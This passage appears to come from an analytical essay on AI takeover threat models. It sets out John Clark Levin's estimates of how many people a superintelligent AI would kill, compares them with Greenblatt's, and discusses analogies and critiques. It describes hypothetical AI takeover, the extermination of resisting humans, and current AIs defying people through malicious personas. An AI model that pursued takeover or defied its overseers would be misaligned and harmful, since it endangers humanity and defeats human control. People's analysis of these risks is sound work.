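The researcher John Clark Levin thinks that stories in which AI kills people incidentally portray people as too passive. If an AI's industry were about to boil the oceans, people would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For people to die as bystanders, the AI would have to disarm them almost instantly without killing them, and then care too little to keep them alive.

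Levin therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total ones:

| Outcome of superintelligent AI | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| It kills less than 1% of people | 63% |
| It kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo | 29% |

If there were a takeover, he would expect about 89% of people to die, far more than Greenblatt's 50%. The 89% follows from the table if every takeover falls into the last two rows and those in the middle row kill half of humanity on average. Greenblatt gives more weight to takeovers that most people survive.

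To support this pattern, Levin compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison suits a direct attack better than damage to the environment, because a ruined harvest can kill almost any share of humanity. In the Rutgers simulations of nuclear winter, the number of people without food rose gradually as the amount of soot increased.

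Levin's point about resistance is stronger. Even in Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended deaths, some people protest violently, and the machines kill them. But he is describing one superintelligence facing all of humanity. Warring factions might have little attention to spare for hungry survivors, or might recruit them.

Levin agrees that incidental deaths are possible, and notes that electronics could survive in far more kinds of climate than people could. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh consequences as rationally as most analyses assume. He argues that when today's AI systems defy people, it is usually because of a lapse, such as hallucinating and losing touch with reality or switching to a malicious persona. An AI that failed in this way might wreck the environment even if it had no rival and could have spared people by giving up almost nothing.
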